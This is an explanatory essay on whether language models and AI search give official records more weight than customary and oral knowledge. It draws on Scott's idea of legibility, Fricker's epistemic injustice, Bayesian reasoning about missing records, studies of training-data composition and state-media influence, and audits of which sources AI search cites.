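# Do language models favour official records over customary and oral knowledge?

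## What legibility means, and when trusting records is a bias

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large amount of text and uses them to answer questions in ordinary language. People ask these models who owns a piece of land, how old a village is, or whether an event took place. A land registry, census office or court may have one answer on paper, while local people have another, which they learned from their parents and never wrote down. Sometimes only one of the two exists. Any answer the model gives puts some weight on the document and some on the unwritten account, and those weights can be right or wrong.

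People who suspect that language models give documents too much weight describe the problem in terms taken from two books: a political scientist's study of why states keep records, and a philosopher's study of whose word people believe.

### How states make land and people readable

In *Seeing Like a State*, the political scientist James C. Scott (1998) used "legibility" to mean how well an official who doesn't know a place can understand it from standard written forms. Scott argued that the premodern state knew very little about its subjects' wealth, landholdings and harvests, or even who they were. Officials responded by fitting varied local practices to a standard grid that a central office could record and monitor. This effort produced permanent surnames, uniform weights, population registers and freehold title.

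His fullest example about land is the cadastral map. Surveyors draw every parcel to scale, and a register links each numbered parcel to an owner who must pay the tax on it. Villagers had little use for the map because they already knew who held the meadow by the river, what its fodder was worth and what dues came with it. The map helped people who did not know these things, such as a newly posted tax official or a speculator buying from a distance.

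Some land arrangements could not be mapped at all. On a large Norwegian farm, each household held a share of the farm's value but no particular piece of ground, so a map of plots and owners could not show its right. In the Russian village of Novoselok, a household might work ten to fifteen scattered strips, which gave it some land of every type, and the village reshuffled the strips as families grew or shrank. The pattern baffled surveyors, but villagers managed it by moving small stakes along one side of a field. When the tsarist government pushed for consolidated farms, some Russian farmers registered a consolidation and went on working their strips as before. Scott calls this the gap between "facts on paper" and "facts on the ground", and he thinks some such gap exists even in quiet times.

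The records also reflected the interests of the people who supplied the information. Where a whole community owed tax together, local officials had good reason to understate its population and acreage and to exaggerate its crop losses. Surveyors took shortcuts too. A Swedish study that Scott cites found that they drew fields as more regular than they really were.

Local knowledge is not always the better guide. A later essay by Scott, carried in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, gives an example from Connecticut. People in Durham call the road to Guilford the Guilford Road, people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, and several other towns nearby have a Durham Road too. These names work well for residents, but an ambulance dispatcher needs to hear "Route 77". In the book, Scott also says he does not admire custom uncritically, because practical knowledge is often bound up with domination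 and exclusion. Customs also vary, which makes them hard to record fairly. After the French Revolution, a deputy named Lalouette proposed to collect all local farming practices and enact them as a rural code. Practices differed even between neighbouring farms, and a code would have let local notables turn their preferred version into law while others lost customary rights they depended on.

Recent writers have applied the idea of legibility to AI, though mostly to the institutions around it. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) examines 22 documents from three cases in which public bodies invited citizens to help govern AI systems. It describes a "legibility trap", in which an agency that relies on documentation for accountability can account only for what it has recorded. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (2025) is more hopeful. It accepts that every standard format makes some information readable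 and other information unreadable, but suggests that language models could help institutions read what fixed metrics leave out. The suggestion has some merit, because a model doesn't need information sorted into columns, as a tax register does, and can take in a long, wandering interview that no form could hold. That ability doesn't determine how much weight the model gives the interview.

### Official, written and spoken

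"Records" and "oral knowledge" are loose terms, and without more precise terms it is easy to misread the evidence about models. The examples in this table are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example: who holds the meadow by the river? |
|---|---|---|
| Official record | A document that a state body makes or keeps | The registry entry that names an owner |
| Written source | Anything in writing, whoever wrote it | A newspaper article about a quarrel over the meadow |
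| Customary knowledge | Rules, rights and facts that a community holds and passes on by practice, often without writing | The rule that a widow keeps her husband's grazing share |
| Oral tradition | An account that has come down by word of mouth from people no longer alive | The story of which family first cleared the ground |
| Testimony | What a living person says they saw, did or were told | A neighbour's statement that she saw the family mowing last June |

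The terms overlap. A transcribed interview with an elder is a written source but not an official record. If a judge quotes it in a ruling, the elder's words become part of an official record. *Large Language Models for Oral History Understanding* (2025) points out that oral accounts hold cultural knowledge that rarely appears in official records, but a text model can classify such an account only after someone has transcribed it.

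A model's answers could be skewed in at least two ways that look alike from outside. It might favour a ministry's statement over a farmer's when it has both in print, or it might treat all printed sources alike but lack whatever nobody published. *AI Literacy* (2026) makes the second kind of claim when it says that AI systems reflect institutional authority in the dominance of formally published sources over oral knowledge traditions. Novels and newspapers are also formally published, so the claim could be correct whether or not models favour the state's version of anything.

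### Fricker's two injustices

The philosopher Miranda Fricker (2008), in *Forum on Miranda FRICKER's Epistemic Injustice*, summarises her 2007 book, which describes two ways of wronging people as knowers. Testimonial injustice occurs when a hearer gives a speaker too little credibility out of prejudice, as when a jury disbelieves a man because of the colour of his skin. Hermeneutical injustice occurs earlier, when a person cannot make sense of an experience because society lacks the concepts for it, and lacks them because the person's group had too little power to help shape them. Her example is a gay man in a society that understands homosexuality only as perverse or shameful. The cure for testimonial injustice is for the hearer to give the speaker the credibility they would have had without the prejudice, which is demanding but does not require believing every speaker.

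*Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) applies both ideas to systems that generate text and images. It begins with Flint, Michigan, where the city council decided in 2013 to draw water from a polluted river. Residents reported discoloured, foul-smelling tap water, and the authorities dismissed their reports until academic investigators found alarming levels of lead. Flint involved no language model, but the case is useful because a measurement independent of both residents and officials showed that the residents were right.

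Kay and colleagues distinguish four forms of injustice. The closest to the question of records is amplification, in which a model picks up social biases in training and repeats them at scale, favouring the voices most common online. The other three are people using models to fabricate prejudiced content, models lacking the concepts to interpret some groups' experience, and unequal access to information. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) identifies testimonial injustice when models downrank or mistranslate what people say in less dominant languages, and hermeneutical injustice when training data lack the words for a community's own concepts. Mollema (2025), in *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI*, goes further and argues that models gradually erode non-Western ways of making sense of the world. He calls this erosion "generative hermeneutical erasure".

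These are largely arguments about what models could do to knowledge, with little evidence of how large the effect is. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) does report measurements, using a two-urn guessing game to distinguish giving a person's report less weight from giving it none.

Fricker's testimonial injustice also only partly fits the problem of records, because it requires prejudice about who is speaking. A model can wrongly discount a village's claims without any such prejudice, because the village has no paperwork. It would be just as wrong about a rich landowner whose title rests on a handshake. This broader fault is called legibility bias, which means giving official or written sources more weight than their reliability on the question warrants, or treating the lack of a record as stronger evidence than it is.

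### Where a preference could enter

A preference for records could enter a model's answers through the training text, post-training, retrieval, or the way the model weighs conflicting passages in the prompt.

Knowledge that nobody wrote down cannot be in the training text, and developers then filter what remains. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, audited four filters for removing harmful text before training, using sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, a blocklist of sexual vocabulary caught 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Two student annotators reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. That sample deliberately over-represented cases where the automated systems disagreed,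 so the percentage does not apply to the web as a whole. The audit examined gender and regional origin, not oral knowledge, but it shows that filtering can reduce mentions of particular groups before training begins.

Post-training follows a model's initial training on raw text and shapes how it behaves towards users. If developers reward answers for relying on authoritative sources, models may learn to give official documents more weight in general, even on questions where the documents are poor. Rules meant to protect people can also have unintended effects. Arnold and colleagues suspect that training models to disregard race leads them to disregard the speaker.

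Many systems also search the web or a database and add the results to the model's input before it answers, a step called retrieval. The search cannot find an account that nobody has put online, and it may rank an online account too low to appear in the results. Mollema uses the philosopher Martin Miragoli's term "epistemic conformism" for the underlying tendency to treat information as relevant only when, and because, it is statistically dominant.

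The last point arises when the prompt contains both accounts and they conflict. An experimenter can then keep a statement the same and change only the source it is attributed to. If the model's answer changes, the model has a source preference.

The four are not independent, since training and post-training shape how a model later weighs passages. Telling them apart still matters for anyone who wants to fix a wrong answer. For example, a model might describe a pasture as unowned. States often see customary land that rests on oral histories this way. Dries (2026) writes in *The Dispossessed* that in Africa the state can read such land only as "empty", "idle" or "public". One test is to add the herders' own account to the prompt and ask again. If the model now reports their claim fairly, it had been missing evidence, and better retrieval might help. If it still says the land is unowned, the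 problem is how it weighs the evidence, and more documents of the same kind will probably not change its answer.

### When reliance on records becomes a bias

Often records deserve the trust they get. To say that a model trusts them too much, one needs a standard for the right amount, and Bayes' rule supplies it. In its odds form the rule reads:

**odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio**

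The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.5 means odds of 1. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio above 1 raises them, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. Arnold and colleagues use the same rule with logarithms, which turns the multiplication into addition.

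Finding no record is also evidence, and it has a likelihood ratio like any other evidence. Suppose a family says it bought a plot of land two generations ago, and the claim is as likely to be true as false before someone searches for a record of the sale. The figures below are invented.

| | Well-registered town | Unregistered village |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a record if the claim is true | 90% | 5% |
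| Chance of a record if the claim is false | 5% | 1% |
| Likelihood ratio of finding no record | 0.10/0.95 ≈ 0.11 | 0.95/0.99 ≈ 0.96 |
| Probability of the claim after finding none | about 0.10 | about 0.49 |
| Likelihood ratio of finding a record | 0.90/0.05 = 18 | 0.05/0.01 = 5 |
| Probability of the claim after finding one | about 0.95 | about 0.83 |

Of 1,000 such claims in the town, 500 are true and 500 are false. Of these, 50 true claims and 475 false ones lack a record, so an unrecorded claim there is true about one time in ten. In the village, 475 true claims and 495 false ones lack a record, so a missing record there is almost no evidence of whether a claim is true.

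A model that applies the town's ratio to the village will put the probability of the family's claim at 0.10 when the evidence supports 0.49. This is the simplest form of legibility bias. A model can just as easily make the opposite mistake. If it defers to the family's word and disregards the missing record in the town, it will end up near 0.5 when it should be near 0.10. In the village, a missing record is only weak evidence against a claim, but a record that does turn up is good evidence for it, because few false claims produce one.

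The hard part in practice is knowing the recording rate, which varies a great deal within a single state. According to the Cato Unbound essay, a third of households in the city of Florence declared a second name in the 1427 census, compared with a fifth in the secondary towns and a tenth in the countryside. A historian who can't find a rural family by surname in those returns has learned almost nothing about whether the family existed.

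A record can be reliable for one purpose and not for another. The Russian farmers who consolidated on paper left entries that were sound evidence of what the state had registered but poor evidence of who ploughed which strip. Scott relates Thomas Jefferson's complaint that landholdings in Massachusetts were 10 to 100 per cent larger than the deeds had granted. Such a deed might be trustworthy about the owner but a very poor guide to the acreage. Where a statute makes the registered person the owner, the entry doesn't just provide evidence of title but creates it. "Who owns this field?" may then have a legal answer and a customary answer, both correct, and a model that gives the legal one without identifying it as such has chosen for the user which question to answer.

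One can combine evidence from several sources by multiplying their likelihood ratios only if the sources are independent, given whether the claim is true. A tax roll that a clerk compiled from a headman's testimony adds little to that testimony, however official the roll looks.

Language models face a further difficulty because they usually see only what their training or search turned up, not the whole register. If the model's search finds only half of the entries in the town's good register, it will find an entry for 45% of true claims and 2.5% of false ones. Finding nothing then has a likelihood ratio of 0.55/0.975, or about 0.56, and the probability that the family's claim is true is about 0.36. A model that assumes the register has no entry because its search found none will still answer 0.10.

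## What written text models are trained on

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents talkie, a language model trained on English text published before 1931. The team chose that cutoff because US copyright still covers later works. The model has 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned from 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) taken from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. A farmer of that period appears in these sources only if he wrote for print, or if a journalist, novelist or court reporter wrote about him.

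In July 2026, three doctoral students, two of them historians, criticised talkie in *The Archive is Not a Toy*. Polay, Farr and Jack point out how much of the past is missing from the training text. Much of what people knew and said was never printed, much of what was printed has not been digitised, and most scanned handwriting has not been transcribed. They argue that talkie therefore presents the views of a narrow elite as the views of 1930. Asked whether it would let a Black professor teach its child, talkie produced a refusal and a defence of segregation. Many people alive in 1930, presumably including Black professors, would have answered differently, but fewer of them got into print.

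The team has not released the training data, so outsiders can't measure how much of it each group wrote. The critics infer from the list of sources that white, male and elite authors probably dominate it, which is a safe inference. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), which describes an experiment with a historical model, acknowledges that surviving texts over-represent literate and institutionally connected people, and that digitisation and training can make the imbalance worse.

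More is lost when software transcribes old pages. Levine and colleagues trained models on the same texts transcribed in different ways. For the same amount of computing, models trained on the output of conventional character-recognition software achieved only 30% of the performance of those trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic clean-up raised this to about 70%. Newer image-reading models make fewer mistakes but sometimes insert modern facts into the old text.

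The team also trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture on FineWeb, a filtered collection of web pages. talkie did worse than the twin on tests of knowledge, and removing questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. talkie is an extreme case because it learned only from text that someone thought worth printing. Current models also learn from blogs, forum posts and online interview transcripts, so the losses the historians describe affect them less severely.

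### What a web crawl contains

Most large models start from Common Crawl. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts it at over 300 billion pages, with 3 to 5 billion more each month. The crawler cannot get past a login, so it misses a lot of social media. The most frequent sites in December 2025 included blogspot.com, wikipedia.org, ebay.com, fandom.com and europa.eu, the European Union's official site.

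It is hard to say how much of this text is official. A crawl has no built-in categories, as *Organize the Web* (2025) explains, and one sample of 200 billion tokens drew on more than 14 million sites. Web address endings give a rough idea. In Common Crawl's table for March 2025, .gov accounts for 0.44% of addresses and .edu for 1.20%. Only US public bodies use .gov, so the figure leaves out every other government. Even so, it is slightly higher than the 0.42% for .id, Indonesia's ending, although many Indonesian sites use .com.

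Official documents therefore seem to be a small part of the crawl, so volume does not obviously explain any lean towards them, at least in English. Copyright may increase their share in other collections. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text, and notes that governments often publish straight into the public domain. Anything a US federal employee writes on the job is free to use, and the collection includes patents going back to 1782. A developer who wants to avoid copyright disputes has good reason to use more official documents and fewer copyrighted works such as memoirs.

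The language shares are much more lopsided. English makes up 44% of Common Crawl, Hindi 0.2% and Tamil 0.04%, according to *Holes in the web*, an October 2025 Aeon essay by Deepak Varuvel Dennison, who studies the design of AI systems at Cornell University. About 7.5% of the world's people speak Hindi. OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, estimates that English accounts for about 20% of all web pages and Hindi for 3.8%. If that is right, Hindi's share of the web is about nineteen times its share of the crawl, and much of the Hindi online never reaches models trained on the crawl. Common Crawl concedes that its data has always favoured English. Vaughan, an engineer at the foundation, reported that volunteers had suggested over 4,700 non-English addresses as starting points for the crawler.

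A widely spoken language can have little text online. More than 69 million people speak Javanese and about 320,000 speak Icelandic, yet *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* finds little Javanese on the platforms that supply training text and a disproportionate amount of Icelandic. W3Techs' *Usage of Javanese as content language broken down by data center providers* (2026) reports that less than 0.1% of websites use Javanese.

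Oral knowledge is missing from training text less because people are illiterate than because they often write in a different language from the one they speak. Javanese speakers go to school and deal with the government in Indonesian, so a village may produce land certificates and council minutes in Indonesian while neighbours argue in Javanese about who farms which plot. A model could have decent coverage of Java and almost none of what Javanese farmers tell each other. Something similar happens within single languages. *Rethinking Indic AI from a Lens of Cultural Heritage Preservation* (Madva, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2026) notes that many Indian languages have a formal variety for education and a quite different spoken one, and that training text is mostly formal.

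*Invisible Languages* calls languages like Javanese "Invisible Giants" and places 27% of the world's languages in that group. The label overstates the size of many of these languages, because a language qualifies if it is above the median in vitality and below the median in online presence, and the median language is tiny compared with Javanese.

In the smallest languages, the available text is often translated scripture, which is neither official nor local. *FineWeb2* (2025), which extends FineWeb beyond English, covers 1,868 combinations of language and script. In 70% of them, more than half the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia, mostly Bible sites. A model trained on these documents would learn the language from translated scripture and could learn almost nothing about the people who speak it.

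State broadcasters fill some of the gap in other languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) matched the FineWeb collections against a list of state media. The list ranges from editorially independent broadcasters such as the BBC to controlled ones such as Russia's RT.

| Language | Share of web pages from state media | Share of those pages from controlled outlets |
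|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |

State media's share of the English text was never more than about 0.6% in any crawl. State media does not necessarily follow the government's line. All of the state media in the Māori row comes from outlets with editorial independence, and a public broadcaster may well interview elders.

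### How quality filters rank pages

Developers discard much of the crawl before training. One common method starts with a small set of texts that the developer considers good, such as Wikipedia articles. The developer trains a classifier to distinguish these texts from ordinary web pages, uses it to score every page, and keeps the highest-scoring pages.

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports a classifier that gave higher scores to shorter texts because its reference texts happened to be short. The same paper finds that this kind of filtering helps mainly by removing bad pages, and that the pages it keeps do not much resemble the reference set. So a filter based on Wikipedia, which requires published sources, will not necessarily leave a corpus of encyclopedia-like prose.

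Training text can favour some communities over others. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which filters trained on Wikipedia and a similar collection preferred text from wealthy, educated, urban areas. *Data Caricatures* (2025) examined 12 open collections and found African American Language in as few as 0.007% of documents. Most of the 16 filters it tested were more likely to keep mainstream white English than African American Language, especially when the text came from social media or song lyrics.

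Rules about length might matter as much for oral material. Before their audit of toxicity filters, Stranisci and colleagues applied a standard clean-up with thresholds of five sentences per page and ten words per sentence. An interview full of short spoken answers could easily fall below the second threshold, though this is a guess based on the rule. None of these studies tested it directly by running land-registry notices and transcribed interviews with elders through the same filters and comparing how many survive.

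### State-scripted news and its effect on answers

Official wording can also reach a model with no sign of its source. The most thorough evidence concerns China. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed central government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches approved political content. They searched for long matching passages in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset derived from Common Crawl.

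Matches appeared in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, which is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share with matches ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest had spread to other parts of the web, where readers and models would not easily recognise the script.

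To measure the effect, the researchers further trained Llama 2 13b, an open model from 2023, on one of three sets of Chinese text: scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or a random sample of the remaining web pages. Every set made the model's answers in Chinese more favourable to the Chinese government, but scripted news had the largest effect. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original almost 80% of the time. The original model answered yes when asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles it answered that China is a democracy.

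This experiment probably overstates the effect of the same articles in ordinary training. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* cautions that recently added documents influence a model more. In a commercial model's training, scripted news is mixed with other text from the beginning.

Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model without the scripted text, so the researchers compared its answers in two languages. They asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English, and nine assistants compared translated pairs of answers without knowing the original language of each. The assistants rated the Chinese answer as more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, but split about evenly on questions unrelated to China. Some of that gap could come from ordinary Chinese writers who hold favourable views for their own reasons. A comparison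 of 37 countries makes state influence more plausible, because models also gave more pro-government answers in the local language where the press was less free.

The original audits date from 2023 and 2024. In 2026 Solomon Messing, a co-author, repeated the main ones on newer models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro. When asked about China's leaders and institutions, every model still gave more pro-government answers in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, pro-government slant tended to be stronger where the press was less free (a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and slant). The newer models also completed distinctive phrases from state media more often than the older ones had.

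These studies measured how favourably a model describes a government. None asked a model to choose between a registry and a villager's account. Still, the results show how the state's account could prevail even if a model has no preference between sources, because a model can repeat a claim simply because it appeared often in the training data. If a thousand newspapers print the same script, a model trained on all of them may treat the copies as independent sources.

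The balance also depends on which publishers block crawlers. Li and colleagues found that controlled outlets supplied 39% of English state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. They attribute the last part of the rise to independent publishers blocking crawlers. These figures use 2025 labels for every year, but 2022 labels produce a similar rise, from 33% to 82%.

### Does missing text explain a preference for records?

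Dennison argues in an essay that models have access to only a small slice of human knowledge. He cites a study of medicinal plants in North America, north-west Amazonia and New Guinea, in which more than 75% of 12,495 distinct uses were unique to one local language. In Bengaluru, the Neeruganti community managed a chain of lakes for centuries, shared out the water and advised farmers on what to plant. People restoring the lakes now ask Neeruganti elders for advice that nobody has written down. An architect told Dennison that it was too late to learn how to make a certain limestone-based brick because the last artisan who knew had died.

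This is a convincing explanation of why a model doesn't know something. No improvement in training will recover the brick recipe. The explanation is less convincing when a model has some text from both sides.

Dennison's answer for that case is "mode amplification". Suppose 60% of the training text names pizza as a favourite food, 30% pasta and 10% biriyani. Asked a hundred times, he says, a model will answer pizza more than sixty times, because training rewards the most probable next word. The effect is real, but the cause he gives is not quite right. Initial training rewards a model for matching the proportions in its text, so a perfectly trained model would say pizza sixty times. The exaggeration comes later, from post-training and from the way software picks words. One common setting, called temperature, sharpens the odds. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares each probability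 and rescales the results:

**pizza = 0.60² / (0.60² + 0.30² + 0.10²) = 0.36 / 0.46 ≈ 78%**

Pasta falls to about 20% and biriyani to about 2%. The same effect applies to competing accounts of a pasture. If 90% of the texts call it state land and 10% report the herders' claim, the herders' version appears in about 1% of answers, even though the model was trained on it. More text from herders would help here, as Dennison would expect.

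If a model still favours the register when both accounts are in the prompt, though, missing training text cannot be the reason. The cause must then be a learned preference for certain kinds of source, or an instruction from the developer. A model could learn this preference from its training text, for example if articles usually treat registers as settling a dispute. That claim differs from Dennison's, and establishing it takes an experiment, such as the tests on Bengali local knowledge in which models answer questions with and without the evidence supplied.

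In an experiment on territorial disputes, Li and colleagues gave four older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, state media articles to consult before answering. Articles from one claimant country moved answers towards that country's claims. When the models drew on articles from all the claimants, their answers agreed more across languages. This shows that text in the prompt can change an answer, but every side was a government, so the experiment did not compare official sources with customary or oral ones.

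Dennison's own essay contains some of the best evidence that missing text is not the whole explanation. A senior figure behind a farming chatbot that serves more than 8 million farmers in four countries told him that it relies mostly on government advisories and databases from development organisations. It leaves out local practices that might work but aren't documented in the research literature. The reason given was that official advice is easier to defend if something goes wrong. Adding records of local practice to the training text would not change that policy.

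*Whose Knowledge Counts?* (Zhao, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a ChatGPT answer about Captain James Cook that mentions his welcome in Hawai'i, rising tensions and his death there in 1779. It omits his attempt to kidnap the island's ruling chief and the diseases his crew brought. Historians have written about both at length, so a lack of text cannot explain the omission. However, one short answer is weak evidence of a pattern, and the model might well have mentioned both if asked.

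Dennison also admits to doubts about unwritten knowledge. His father refused surgery for a tumour on the tongue and took a traditional herbal remedy, and the tumour disappeared, but Dennison doubts that the remedy was the cause. He is right to, since one recovery is weak evidence that a remedy worked. A model that recommended herbs over surgery because of this story would make a worse mistake than the one he complains about.

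### Recording oral knowledge, and who controls the recordings

If missing text is part of the problem, writing down more customary and oral knowledge could help. SEVA, an Indian non-profit, has documented more than 8,600 local practices in farming and animal husbandry by going from village to village. Speech recognition could speed up this slow work, but training the software requires recordings paired with accurate transcripts, which small languages usually lack. In Hawai'i, the Lauleo project asked the public to contribute recordings in Hawaiian to improve such software. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, has built speech recognition for Māori from recordings that speakers volunteered.

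Transcription also introduces errors. Image-reading models inserted modern facts into talkie's old books, and a speech model might similarly replace an unfamiliar place name with a common one. In a land dispute, the place name may be the most important detail. Kannada speakers in Bengaluru and Dharwad use different words for money, as Madva and colleagues note, so software trained on one city's speech could mistranscribe the other's.

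Recording SEVA's 8,600 practices makes them available to a model but doesn't establish which ones work. SEVA's founder told Dennison that funders question the practices' scientific basis, while universities have little incentive to test them. Some universities, he said, suggest that SEVA should pay for the tests itself.

The more serious objection is that developers may have no right to collect the knowledge. Indigenous data sovereignty is the principle that a people should control data about themselves and how others use it. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance set out what this requires in the CARE principles: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Zhao and colleagues report the fear that, without such control, digitisation lets companies take cultural material to train AI and return nothing to the community. In Bhattacharjee's *Indigenous data stewardship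 stands against extractivist AI*, the literary scholar David Gaertner argues that "openness" can strengthen colonial patterns even when well intended. Some communities also restrict certain stories to initiated people or to one season of the year, and publishing a transcript would break that rule however well the model used it.

Gaertner's example of wampum belts complicates the idea that recording means writing. The belts record alliances and political relations, and communities maintain these records through memory and performance. A caption under a photograph of a belt would convey very little of what the belt records.

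The usual reply is that communities can run the projects themselves. *Invisible Languages* calls for communities to govern datasets and receive a share of the money that AI systems make from them. Te Hiku keeps its recordings under a licence that gives Māori a say in their use. The educators in Zhao and colleagues' workshops wanted tools that trace a source's genealogy, meaning who passed the knowledge to whom. Ordinary web text rarely preserves this information.

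Consent is easier to respect in retrieval than in training. A community that hosts its own archive can decide which systems may search it and can close it later. Agreeing to training is, for practical purposes, permanent because, as Waight and colleagues point out, developers cannot easily remove the influence of particular texts without damaging the model.

Refusal also has a drawback, because it may leave the ministry's version as the only one a model can find. The community is entitled to accept that, but a developer can reduce the harm by not treating a missing record as evidence that there was nothing to record. A people that keeps most of its sacred sites secret is missing from the records by choice, unlike the unregistered village. If a mining company asks a model whether a hill is sacred and is told there is no record of it, the company has learned almost nothing about whether the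 hill is sacred.

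## Which sources AI search cites, and Wikipedia's rule on published sources

A chatbot that searches the web before answering can find text that its training data lacked. A community's account can therefore reach the user even if the model wasn't trained on it, but only after several more steps.

### How a page becomes a citation

Suppose someone asks an AI search service who may graze animals on a certain pasture, and the herders there follow a customary rule. The service works in roughly five steps.

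1. A program called a crawler visits web pages and copies them. If nobody has put the herders' rule online, it drops out here.
2. The service builds an index, a searchable list of what each page contains. A recording without a transcript gives the index little to match with a question, and a transcript in the herders' language may not match a question in English.
3. A ranking system orders the matching pages by relevance and by signs of reputation, such as links from other sites. Few sites link to a herders' association, so its page may rank low.
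4. The service selects a small number of pages or passages and places them in the language model's prompt.
5. The model writes an answer and attaches links. It can link to the herders' page and still leave out the rule.

Site owners can also opt out of AI search. For *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), Grossman, Smith and colleagues ran 11,500 queries in December 2025 through ordinary Google search, Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above the results) and the chatbot model Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers, including the BBC, Reuters and Nature, that appeared regularly in the other two. All 21 had used the Google-Extended setting to keep their sites out of Gemini's training and answers.

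The fourth step also draws on sources outside the top ordinary results. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) issued 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026. Of the domains the AI Overviews cited, 29.8% did not appear on the first page of results for the same query. *User First Intelligence* (2026), a study of search and AI-answer analytics, cites a survey of 45 studies on how sites can get AI search to cite them. The survey found that the most reproducible influences on citation were how closely a page matched the topic and where it appeared in the material given to the model.

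A link does not show that the answer used the page. Zhen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?*, could trace links to particular sentences on two platforms, DeepSeek and Tencent Yuanbao. The average answer listed 10.5 sources but did not refer to about 3.5 of them in its text. A link also does not show that the answer reported the page accurately. Xu and colleagues split the AI Overviews into 98,020 claims and found that 4.1% conflicted with the cited pages. For another 7.0%, the text that their software could retrieve did not address the claim.

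Outsiders see only the question and the finished answer. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) points out that a pattern in the sources could come from how the model reads the question, from retrieval or from the choice of citations, and that an outside audit cannot separate these. If the herders' page is missing from an answer, the search may have ranked it too low or the model may not have used it. Separating the model's effect from the others requires a direct test for source preference.

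### How much of what AI search cites is official

Three audits from 2026 counted citations to government sites and reported figures of 33.0%, 7 to 9%, and 4.5%. Much of the gap arises because the teams divided their counts by different totals.

The highest figure is from *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), in which Allaham and Diakopoulos put 712 English questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They left out questions specific to countries other than the United States. Among the 25 domains that the four services cited most, government sites received 33.0% of the citations and Wikipedia 15.2%. Allaham and Diakopoulos call this a "relatively strong reliance on official sources".

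But those 25 domains received only 23.8% of all citations, so the government sites among them account for about 7.9% of the total (0.330 × 0.238) and Wikipedia for 3.6%. The full government share must be somewhat higher, because agencies outside the top 25 also received citations. However, the government count includes PubMed Central and PubMed. The US government runs both, but they hold or list journal papers, mostly by researchers who don't speak for the state. Without these two sites, the 7.9% falls to about 4.2%.

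*Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used 11,000 questions that people had typed into Google around 2018, with 1,000 on each of 11 topics such as music, sport and religion. It calculated shares out of all citations and ran the same questions through ordinary Google search. Zhen and colleagues, who work at an AI-search monitoring company, submitted 614 queries to the web and app versions of four Chinese services, three times each. They designed the queries to study how brands appear in answers, so a low share of citations to government sources is unsurprising.

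| Audit | System | Government share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allaham and Diakopoulos | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity | 33.0% | Citations to the 25 most cited domains |
| Same data, recalculated | Same | About 7.9% | All citations, counting only government sites in the top 25 |
| Same data, without PubMed Central and PubMed | Same | About 4.2% | As above |
| Huang and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini with web search | 7.0% | All citations |
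| | Google AI Overviews | 8.5% | All citations |
| | Perplexity with Grok 4.1 Fast | 9.1% | All citations |
| | Ordinary Google search | 7.9% | All first-page results |
| Zhen and colleagues | Doubao, DeepSeek, Tencent Yuanbao, Qwen | 4.5% | 159,423 citations whose site type was clear |

The category in the audit by Huang and colleagues also includes "institutional" sites, so even the rows with similar denominators count slightly different things.

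### Does AI search favour government pages?

None of these shares shows a preference by itself. In the Chinese audit, government sites received 14.7% of citations on legal questions and 8.2% on healthcare, but between 1% and 4% in most consumer fields. Ministries publish statutes but don't review hotels, so even a service with no preference for official sources would cite them more often on law than on hotels.

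To detect a preference, one has to compare what a service cited with what it could have cited:

**selection ratio = share of citations ÷ share of the relevant pages available**

A ratio above 1 means that government pages make up a larger share of the service's citations than of the relevant pages. If government sites publish 4% of the relevant pages and receive 8% of the citations, the ratio is 2. If they publish 16%, the same 8% gives a ratio of 0.5.

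No outsider knows the full set of relevant pages, so auditors use ordinary search results as a stand-in. Based on Huang and colleagues' figures, the ratio is about 0.9 for GPT-4o-mini with search, 1.1 for AI Overviews and 1.2 for Perplexity. All three are close to 1. The comparison is rough because Google produced an AI Overview for only 57.8% of the questions but ordinary results for nearly all of them.

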